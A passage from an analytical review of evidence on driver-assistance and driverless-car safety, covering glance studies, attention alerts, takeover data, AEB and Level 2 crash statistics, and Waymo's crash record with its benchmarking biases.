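The evidence on where drivers look is more consistent. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in non-critical motorway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and 22% of the glances down or to the centre screen that were unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found that downward glances and hands-free driving increased immediately after drivers engaged Autopilot. That looks more like a decision to do something else than the gradual loss of vigilance that laboratory experiments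 measure.

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses a year of eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes test cars, which employees also drove to work and for leisure. Drivers' glances inside the car were shorter at higher speeds and longer when lane centring was on.

### What a longer glance costs

The two-car model shows how a longer gap and a longer glance offset each other. Suppose the driver looks away for g seconds while following at a time gap of T seconds. During the glance the car ahead makes an emergency stop, and the ACC does not respond. If the driver brakes half a second after looking up, roughly the delay in Markkula and colleagues' recordings, and both cars brake equally hard, they collide if the car ahead starts braking during the first

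g + 0.5 − T

seconds of the glance. At a 1.4-second gap, this dangerous window is 0.1 seconds for a one-second glance, 1.1 seconds for a two-second glance and 2.1 seconds for a three-second glance. One two-second glance is therefore as dangerous as 11 one-second glances, which is why the length of glances matters more than the total time spent looking away.

Each extra second of gap offsets an extra second of looking away from the road. If ACC lengthens the gap from 1.4 to 2 seconds, the dangerous window of a two-second glance shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5 seconds. If the driver uses the longer gap to look away for 2.6 seconds, the window is 1.1 seconds again.

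The calculation assumes that drivers look away without regard to the danger. In *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Olleja (2026) tested this for drivers following another car. The drivers looked away less often and more briefly as the time to collision fell, but they adapted only modestly to the risk from a short time gap. This makes sense, because a driver following steadily at a one-second gap is not closing in on the car ahead and sees no threat. The assumption is therefore nearly right for a sudden stop ahead but wrong for a hazard that develops slowly.

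With working ACC, though, the car brakes whether or not the driver is looking. If the ACC misses one sudden stop in 20, the driver's dangerous windows would have to total 20 times as long as in manual driving for the risk to be the same. By this estimate, the distraction in the Volvo trial could be compatible with a net gain in safety. The distraction could also be much more dangerous than it looks, because misses are concentrated in situations such as approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed. The half-second response is also optimistic for drivers who expect the car to brake.

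### How drivers adapt to attention alerts

Alerts are supposed to keep the driver watching. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by sensing turning force on the steering wheel.

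The first alert was silent, with an icon, a message and a flashing blue light on the centre screen. If the driver did not respond, the car added one tone, then two, then a continuous tone while it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the alerts by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or moving a stalk. In about 3% of alerts, they nudged the wheel with something other than a hand, such as a knee.

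Between the first and fourth weeks, alerts that went past the first stage fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Alerts that stopped at the first stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, or about one every three miles. From ten seconds before these mild alerts until ten seconds after them, drivers spent more time in week four than in week one with no hands on the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road and the screen (up 9 points) and doing tasks unrelated to driving (up 9 points). They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

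The alerts did change behaviour, and Mueller and colleagues are right that drivers learned to avoid the harsher stages, but they did this by learning the system's timing. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says that people trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. Shorter lapses are probably safer than long ones, by the arithmetic above, but the study did not measure how distraction changed over whole trips, so it can't show that drivers became more attentive overall.

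The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. In 52% of the mild alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers had to read the alert on a screen, which drew their eyes from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a mild alert and 56% during it. In the second half of the Volvo trial, group B always kept at least one hand on the wheel while using Pilot Assist, yet was distracted for a quarter of that time.

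Lockouts may have more effect on the worst offenders. Drivers in the Tesla trial were locked out 16 times, nine in the first week and one in the last, but one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the decline is mostly due to that driver. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds.

Cameras that track gaze come closer to measuring attention, but drivers could learn the cameras' timing too. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (2024), Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects that new international rules let drivers look away for up to five seconds, 2.5 times as long as he says is considered safe. At a 1.4-second gap, a five-second glance has a dangerous window of 4.1 seconds, nearly four times as long as a two-second glance has.

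Mütze also describes an analysis of Autopilot users that found no dangerous over-trust and suggested that the system's frequent imperfections kept them alert. Perez and colleagues report that Autopilot drivers in MIT's recordings dealt with a "tricky situation" once every 9.2 miles on average. Such situations become rarer as the systems improve, so trials with cars from 2017 or 2020 may overstate how closely drivers watch the newest ones.

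### What happens when drivers take over

The largest recent collection, described in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), contains 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after a Level 2 system switched off. The cars ran openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can install themselves. In about two thirds of the clips, openpilot only logged data while the carmaker's own system drove.

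Wang and Zhou excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. In 2,031 of the remaining takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

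This is partly physics. With a gap s and a closing speed c, the time to collision s/c starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, at more than c²/s. A car closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle 25 metres ahead must slow at more than 1 m/s² relative to it, and brakes take time to build up force. The 78.5% shows that a takeover is only the start of the recovery, so a safety assessment that ends when the driver touches the brake misses the closest moment. It does not show that the automation made these approaches more dangerous, because the same happens when an unassisted driver brakes.

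The clips also give some idea of why drivers take over. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after takeovers, then used it to predict how a human would have braked in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car ahead was growing larger in their view faster than the model predicted, which suggests that many of them were watching and noticed that their own car was not slowing as they would have.

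The researchers reviewed 749 critical clips by eye, and 323 showed the car closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of these, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. These look like the missed detections behind silent failures, though the logs do not show which vehicle the carmaker's software was tracking. The clips have no video of the driver, so they cannot show whether those who braked latest had been looking at a phone.

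Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation switched itself off, drivers took shorter glances at the road and looked back and forth between it and the instrument panel, probably to find out what the car was doing.

### Who switches it on, and how rare crashes are

In most of these studies, drivers decide when to use the automation, so the automated and manual miles are driven in different conditions. Perez and colleagues followed 47 Subarus and found that drivers used Level 2 mostly on motorways. An earlier study they cite found that the odds of using it were nearly twice as high in clear weather as in cloud, rain or fog. In Sanbonmatsu and Strayer's study, drivers used it less when the road was demanding.

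Drivers choose when to use partial automation, which can bias the results in either direction. If they use it mainly on easy roads, it looks safer because those roads have fewer hazards. It also looks more distracting, because people are more likely to eat or text on easy roads. Some drivers may even switch it on because they want to answer a message. Researchers could separate these effects from those of the automation by making it available only on randomly chosen days.

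The recordings also provide less evidence about driving in poor light. Reagan and colleagues left out video that was too dark to code, and Mueller and colleagues could not code glances in about a third of mild alerts and 11 of the 16 lockouts, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. Yet both fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in 2024 happened at night.

The main limitation of this method is that crashes are too rare. The Subarus in Perez and colleagues' study covered 191,328 miles, 28,048 of them with Level 2 on, with no crashes and nine near-crashes. At about two crashes per million miles, the real rate that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the expected number of crashes is 0.4 in the whole sample and 0.06 in the Level 2 miles, so the absence of crashes is almost no evidence of safety. Varotto and colleagues found 13 cases of hard braking and seven of very short times to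 collision, too few for a statistical test.

If automation halved a rate of two crashes per million miles, researchers would need about 25 million miles with it on and another 25 million with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly 900 times the distance the Subarus drove with Level 2 automation on, and only the crash and insurance records of whole fleets cover such distances.

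## Crash and insurance records of cars with driver assistance

Crash and insurance records cover far more driving than any recording study. The largest collection matches 98 million US cars with 21.2 million police-reported crashes, enough to measure the effect of a common function precisely. But police reports seldom give the speed before impact, and neither the police nor the insurer usually knows whether the driver had a function switched on. Most studies therefore compare cars that have a function with cars that lack it, regardless of whether drivers used it.

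### From crash counts to an estimate

Cars with AEB tend to be newer than cars without it and have different kinds of owners, so directly comparing their crash rates would be misleading. Researchers therefore compare cars of the same model. Because many functions are optional extras, they ask the carmaker which cars were built with them, then find those cars in crash reports by their identification numbers.

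Researchers also adjust for the driver's age. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, found that Nissan drivers under 25 hit the car ahead on motorways about 2.5 times as often per mile as those aged 25 to 64, while drivers aged 65 and over did so half as often. Without this adjustment, a function that appeals to older buyers would look protective even if it had no effect.

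Researchers also need to know how far each group of cars drove. Cicchino used odometer readings from inspections, services and sales. The alternative is a control crash, a type of crash that the function can't affect. For AEB, the usual choice is a crash in which another vehicle runs into the back of the car. A car that covers twice the distance should suffer this about twice as often, with or without AEB, so the count of these crashes can stand in for mileage. Engineers call this quasi-induced exposure. The estimate is

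effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

where "striking" counts the cars that hit the vehicle ahead and "struck" counts the cars that another vehicle hit from behind.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers and NHTSA set up in 2018, uses this method in its main studies. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked the method on 8.6 million cars for which carmakers had supplied mileage. Nine carmakers each contributed a small SUV model and a pickup model.

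| | Cars with AEB | Cars without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Striking crashes | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Struck crashes | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Miles (millions) | 66,761 | 23,680 |

Cars with AEB had 0.24 striking crashes per struck crash, compared with 0.50 for cars without it, a reduction of 53%. They had 0.09 striking crashes per million miles, compared with 0.22, a reduction of 58%. After PARTS adjusted for model year, calendar year, state and whether the car belonged to a fleet, the reductions were 48% and 50%. This agreement is good evidence that struck crashes, the control, can substitute for mileage.

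This method is slightly imperfect, because cars with AEB were also struck less often, by 6% per mile after adjustment. Correcting for this would raise the 48% to about 51%. Track tests measure false braking poorly, but if AEB often braked for nothing, vehicles behind would run into these cars more often, and they don't seem to. A small increase in such crashes could still be hidden if people who buy AEB brake more smoothly than others.

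Neither method can fully separate the effect of AEB from the habits of the people who buy it. Drivers who always leave a long gap rarely hit the car ahead, but they are hit from behind as often as anyone else. If cautious drivers prefer cars with AEB, some of their caution will count as an effect of the function. But for caution to explain the whole result, its buyers would have to be half as likely as other drivers of the same age to hit the car ahead even without AEB, which is implausible.

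### AEB roughly halves rear-end crashes

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates how much each function reduces the crashes it is meant to prevent. It covers cars from model years 2015 to 2023 in 16 states.

| Function and target crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
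| Pedestrian AEB: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping: leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% | Not significant |
| The same with lane centring: leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

(For pedestrian AEB, "all crashes" means all those with a possible or confirmed injury, because the police often don't record the others.)

The 95% confidence interval for AEB in all crashes runs from 48.5% to 49.7%, but this reflects only chance. The real uncertainty is wider, since adjusting for a handful of factors in the mileage test moved the estimate by five points. IIHS estimates, which don't depend on PARTS, are almost the same, at about 50%. This independence matters because, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the US government pays for PARTS but every decision requires the agreement of all participants.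 A carmaker could therefore in principle block an analysis. PARTS also doesn't publish results by brand, and its average hides differences as large as those on the test track.

Newer AEB systems seem to work better. The estimated reduction in all rear-end crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. The later figure relies on an extrapolation, because by 2020 so many new cars had AEB that too few without it were left for comparison. PARTS estimated how the crashes of cars without AEB had changed over model years 2015 to 2019 and assumed that the trend continued.

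AEB prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that these more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. An earlier IIHS analysis, summarised in *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026), found that the rear-end crashes that cars with AEB still had were more likely to happen on snow or ice (odds ratio 1.83) and on roads with limits of 70 mph or more (odds ratio 1.49). PARTS also found that AEB was less effective in the dark. These findings are consistent with Ford's admission that its AEB probably won't respond to a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed. A separate estimate for deaths alone was too unstable to use, so these data don't show that AEB halves deaths in rear-end crashes.

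PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) also looks for conditions in which AEB works less well, by comparing how often cars in rear-end crashes had it. Among 495,253 rear-end crashes, cars with AEB made up a larger share than average on wintry roads, on curves and among older drivers. This could mean that AEB works less well there, or that people in snowy places and older people are more likely to own cars with AEB. PARTS compared the pattern with that in control crashes, but says that it did not measure effectiveness directly.

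The most useful comparison for judging the role of driver reactions is between cars that only warn the driver and cars that also brake automatically. In a 2017 IIHS study that Anowar and colleagues also summarise, cars with collision warning alone had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and cars with both warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 50% fewer. Most of the extra benefit probably comes from crashes in which the driver reacted too late or braked too gently. The comparison is imperfect because the cars with AEB may have differed in other ways.

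Real AEB therefore seems about as effective as the models section's example system, which missed half of all hazards but still prevented nearly half of the collisions.

Pedestrian AEB has a much smaller effect, 8.5% (95% interval 3.6% to 13.2%). This fits the track results in the dark. Most of these systems are also older than those that did better in recent tests. PARTS (2026) found that crashes with pedestrians and cyclists aged 15 to 19 involved an unusually large share of cars with pedestrian AEB. This may be because teenagers step out suddenly, but the records don't show how the victims moved.

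### Injuries in the other car

AEB mainly protects people in the vehicle ahead from a driver who fails to stop. Anowar and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), that AEB cuts insurance claims for injuries to people in other vehicles by 24%. In their own study, from October 2026, they examine whether a function on one car also makes injury less likely when a crash happens.

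The study used 2,273 rear-end crashes and 1,216 same-direction sideswipes from Texas police reports for 2023 to 2025 and identified which functions were standard on each car. Because both drivers experience the same impact, it estimated their chances of injury together. Drivers of the struck car were injured in 21.3% of the rear-end crashes and 12.5% of the sideswipes.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, showed the clearest benefit to the other driver. When the striking car had it, the struck driver's chance of injury was 3.6 to 7.3 percentage points lower in rear-end crashes and 10.2 points lower in sideswipes. When the striking car had lane departure warning, the struck driver's chance of injury was about 7.8 points lower in sideswipes. No function on the struck car made a detectable difference to the striking driver's chance of injury. Collision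 warning, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control made no detectable difference for either driver.

The missing AEB effect does not conflict with the PARTS result. AEB prevents many crashes, which therefore never enter the sample. If these are mainly the milder ones, the remaining crashes will look severe even though the car braked before impact. Anowar and colleagues also conclude that these functions help mainly by preventing crashes.

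The stability control result is weaker than it looks. The US has required the function on new cars since the 2012 model year, so a car without it is nearly always old, and the sample doesn't allow a clean separation of the effects of stability control and the car's age. In the sideswipe model, the struck driver's chance of injury was also 14 points higher when the striking car was less than five years old than when it was 16 or older. This difference is larger than the estimated benefit of stability control, and it makes little physical sense. Anowar and colleagues suggest that differences in how people report minor injuries may explain it. They present all their estimates as associations, and the stability control estimate needs a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

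### Why crashes per mile can mislead

AEB is normally on whenever the car is moving, so researchers can compare cars with and without it over all their miles. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, as *Driving with Influence* (2026) notes, so the difference in crashes per mile with the system on and off partly reflects the type of road.

Suppose cars have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, whether or not the system is on. People driving manually cover 30% of their miles on motorways, so their crash rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. People using the system cover 90% of their miles there, so their rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The system appears to halve the crash rate, although it has no effect on safety. A system that raised the crash rate by 50% on every road would have a rate of 1.8 and look 25% safer than manual driving.

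The three-to-one ratio is realistic. According to figures that Cicchino cites, interstates accounted for 26% of the miles driven in the US in 2021 but only 10% of the crashes, so the crash rate per mile was about 3.2 times as high on other roads. A system that did nothing to prevent crashes would therefore have a crash rate 62% below the national average if drivers used it only on interstates.

Comparing new cars with the national average adds another bias. In the PARTS mileage data, cars from model years 2018 to 2023 had 2.17 crashes per million miles, 37% fewer than the national figure of 3.46. Inaccurate data may explain part of the gap, but new cars have different drivers and better basic equipment than the average car. If the two biases multiply, new cars with a system that did nothing for safety and was used only on interstates would look about three quarters safer than the average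 car.

These biases apply to the figures that carmakers publish. Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with Autopilot on and for driving with only its active safety functions, such as AEB. Goodall (2024) adjusted these rates for the share of driving on motorways and found them closer together than Tesla had reported, according to Cicchino. The size of the published gap therefore can't be taken as the size of Autopilot's benefit. The adjustment leaves out other differences between the two kinds of driving, so it doesn't show that Autopilot is useless or dangerous. The same problem affects any carmaker's comparison of miles with its system on to all other miles, or to the national average.

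A better comparison uses crashes on the same type of road. Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, and found no meaningful difference, according to Cicchino. A later study of data sent by the cars found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. Less hard braking might mean fewer crashes, but drivers choose when to switch the system on, even on the same road, and that could also explain the difference.

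In a 2017 study, HLDI compared claims for the same Tesla Model S cars before and after a software update added Autopilot. Collision claims, which pay for damage to the policyholder's own car, fell by 13%. This comparison has the advantage of keeping the car and usually the owner the same. However, Tesla also added automatic lane changes and a function to avoid side collisions during the update period, and HLDI did not know which software each car was running. No other type of claim changed significantly, including claims for damage to other people's vehicles, which should fall if there are fewer rear-end crashes.

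Raw crash counts are even less informative. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) found that Tesla reported the most crashes, based on reports that carmakers must file under a federal order. These counts can't be converted to crash rates without the miles driven by each company's cars, and a carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for complaints.

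Carmakers could largely correct for differences between roads themselves, because many of their cars transmit location, speed and the state of the automation. They could publish crashes per mile by type of road, light and weather, with the system on and off, using the same definition of a crash for both.

### Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation

The best-known independent evidence comes from insurers. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) compared 2018 Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, with otherwise similar ones that did not. It concluded that early evidence suggested the system prevented crashes. Rogues with the system had 12% fewer property damage claims, which pay for damage to other people's vehicles, and 43% fewer claims for injuries to people outside the car.

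The data were too limited to support that conclusion. Cars with ProPILOT Assist made up only 2% of the insured time in the study, around 9,000 car-years. The 43% figure was not statistically significant. Only one of the five types of claim fell significantly, the one for injuries to the car's own occupants in states with no-fault insurance. Even if the system had no effect, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. HLDI warned that crediting lane centring with the reductions "may be premature", since lane departure systems had not consistently reduced claims before.

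HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021 with more data, and the benefit disappeared. Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer property damage claims than those without, but neither ACC nor ProPILOT Assist was associated with a further reduction. BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017 with warning and AEB had 13% fewer property damage claims, and those that also had ACC had 25% fewer. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, was not associated with a statistically significant further reduction.

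Even the extra benefit of BMW's ACC in the claim rates may come from AEB. Cicchino found that BMWs with ACC also had a better AEB system, which combined radar with a camera. On some models it worked at all speeds, while the radar-only version stopped working above 35 mph.

The reductions of 8% and 13% are smaller than the 49% that PARTS found, but the figures measure different things. Property damage claims include scrapes in car parks and collisions at junctions, which AEB does little to prevent. As IIHS (2024) points out, the claims data also don't show the type of road or whether the system was on, so low-speed bumps could hide a benefit confined to motorways.

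Cicchino looked for such a hidden benefit in police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures, which partial automation might prevent, and separated those on motorways from those on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The slower roads served as a check, because ProPILOT Assist's lane centring works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on local streets. If the system was preventing crashes, Rogues equipped with it should have had lower crash rates than other Rogues on motorways and about the same rates on the slower roads.

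| Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist | Motorways | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, compared with AEB alone | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departures, compared with lane departure prevention alone | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The cars did better on motorways, but they did even better on slow roads, where the system was hardly ever on, so something else about the cars or their owners must account for much of the difference. Headlights may explain part of it. Cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and the difference in lane departures on motorways was largest in the dark, at 43%. Other IIHS research had found that headlights with its second-best rating cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones. Headlights can't easily explain the difference in rear-end crashes, though, since the car ahead has tail lights. BMWs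 with Driving Assistant Plus had 11% fewer lane departures on motorways, but the result was compatible with anything from 32% fewer to 17% more.

The one good objection to the slow-road check is again the mileage problem. Cicchino could not split the cars' mileage by road type, so she divided both sets of crashes by total miles. Suppose buyers of ProPILOT Assist did 40% of their driving on motorways and other Rogue owners did 30%, with the buyers' share on slow roads lower to match. After correcting for this, the crash rate for cars with the system would be about 45% lower on motorways, instead of 26%, and about a third lower on slow roads, instead of 43%. The difference would then be larger on motorways, as expected if the system works.

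How often drivers use these systems counts strongly against that reading. In an IIHS trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners were similar, a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on could cut their motorway total by only about 20%, less than the observed 26% and far less than 45%. Owners who used Super Cruise had it on for 40% of the miles where it was available, and 28% of the cars with it were never driven with it on. Even at 40% use, ProPILOT Assist would have to prevent about two thirds of the rear-end crashes that AEB alone would miss to produce the 26% reduction. Nobody has measured how much Rogue owners used it, but a large effect is hard to believe.

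Partial automation may still have a modest effect on crashes. If it prevented a quarter of crashes while on and drivers used it for 20% of their motorway miles, cars with it would have 5% fewer motorway crashes. The data include only 73 rear-end motorway crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, and chance alone can move such a number by more than 20% in either direction. A small increase in crashes would be just as hard to detect as a small reduction. David Harkey of IIHS compares partial automation to conveniences such as power windows or heated seats, which is a reasonable way to treat it until better evidence arrives.

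### Evidence on newer systems

The Nissan and BMW systems are early designs, and newer ones may do better. The most recent large estimate for lane centring comes from PARTS and covers cars up to model year 2023. Cars with lane centring had about the same reduction in road-departure crashes as cars with only lane departure warning and lane keeping, both for all such crashes and for those with moderate or worse injuries. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely in both cases, so PARTS found no clear gain from adding lane centring to lane keeping, even with thousands of crashes in each group.

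The PARTS result is stronger evidence than the Nissan study because the sample is much larger, but it is weaker evidence about partial automation than it first seems. PARTS knew which cars had lane centring but not who used it, and some of those cars may not have combined it with ACC into a full Level 2 system. The control crash, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, is also less suitable here because it tends to happen in busier places, while cars leave the road mostly on fast rural roads. When PARTS tested lane functions against real mileage, the estimated reduction was 13%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 25% increase. PARTS (2026) found that cars with lane centring accounted for an unusually large share of road departures among drivers of 65 and over and on roads with three lanes or with five or more. The function may work badly in these conditions, or cars that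 have it may be driven in them more often.

Better data on when drivers use these systems would help, but the systems can prevent only a small share of crashes. Cicchino reports that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half their miles there, even a perfect system would prevent about 3% of all crashes, and AEB and lane keeping would already have prevented some of those.

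## Crash records of driverless fleets

A driverless taxi does all its own driving, so researchers know that the automation was on in every crash. No supervisor can get distracted or step in at the last second, although remote staff can advise the car in confusing situations. These fleets' crash records therefore give the most direct evidence on whether machines crash less often than people. The main difficulty is estimating how often people would have crashed on the same streets.

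### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes far more data than any other operator. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million miles for the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total came in the following six months.

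The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

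These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts. Chance has almost no effect on the human figures, which are based on billions of miles, but an error in that benchmark would shift every row. The count of three may also grow, because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the police report by publication.

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The estimate has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

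### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, repeated the comparison for IIHS with a different method. They started with the 1,692 reports that operators filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates and reports of events on private land, manual driving or incidents that were not crashes, such as a car running over small debris, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from the operators' descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

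Over 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

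This check is independent of Waymo's analysis but still relies on mileage that the company publishes voluntarily. Other operators do not publish theirs, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 50 crashes in the "yes or maybe" group, 41 of them in driverless operation. Teoh and colleagues thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of those 41, compared with 16% of Waymo's 64. Without Cruise's mileage, it is impossible to tell from these figures how dangerous its cars were. Waymo's record should not be treated as representative of the whole industry, since a company with a poor record has less reason to publish it.

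### How the benchmark moves the answer

The definition of a crash affects the comparison most. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report even substantial damage. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate if Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 crashes they attributed to its cars without a human operator, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 clear cases.

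They call their count conservative because police involvement appears in the data for only 68% of the crashes they coded "yes" and 42% of those they coded "maybe". But they leave out the crashes they coded "no", 16% of which also had police involvement. Applying the three percentages across all 736 crashes gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 in their estimate. Scaling Waymo's count up to match would shrink the reduction from 68% to about 64%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

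Towing is a misleading measure of crash severity for robotaxis, because operators collect a car that cannot resume automated driving even if the damage is slight. Jang's data, which cover all operators, include 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If any tow makes a crash serious, reversing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but if only tows of the other vehicle count, driverless cars have no serious reversing crashes.

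Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The company does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

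The choice of comparison area has a larger effect. Both analyses exclude freeways, but Waymo also weights the human crash rate by the parts of each city where its cars drive, which gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found a human rate of 1.27, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark but would be 64% lower than this one. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for taxis that work mostly in dense districts, but the gap between the two benchmarks is far wider than any of the statistical intervals. Neither analysis adjusts for the time of day. It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data and 27% of the human ones, so the taxis may do more of their driving at night, when people crash more often.

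Analysts can also go wrong by comparing crashed vehicles with crashes. A fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, but national statistics often count crashes, most of which involve two or more vehicles. In 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. If a fleet with average risk compared its crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile, it would look nearly 80% worse than average.

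Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Six of those 31 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the empty cars had produced injuries at the same rate as the occupied ones, the 81% reduction would have been about 74%. Waymo replies, reasonably, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore explain a modest part of the drop in injury crashes but not the drop in airbag crashes.

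The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars. It is the right benchmark for judging how robotaxis affect safety on today's roads, but beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

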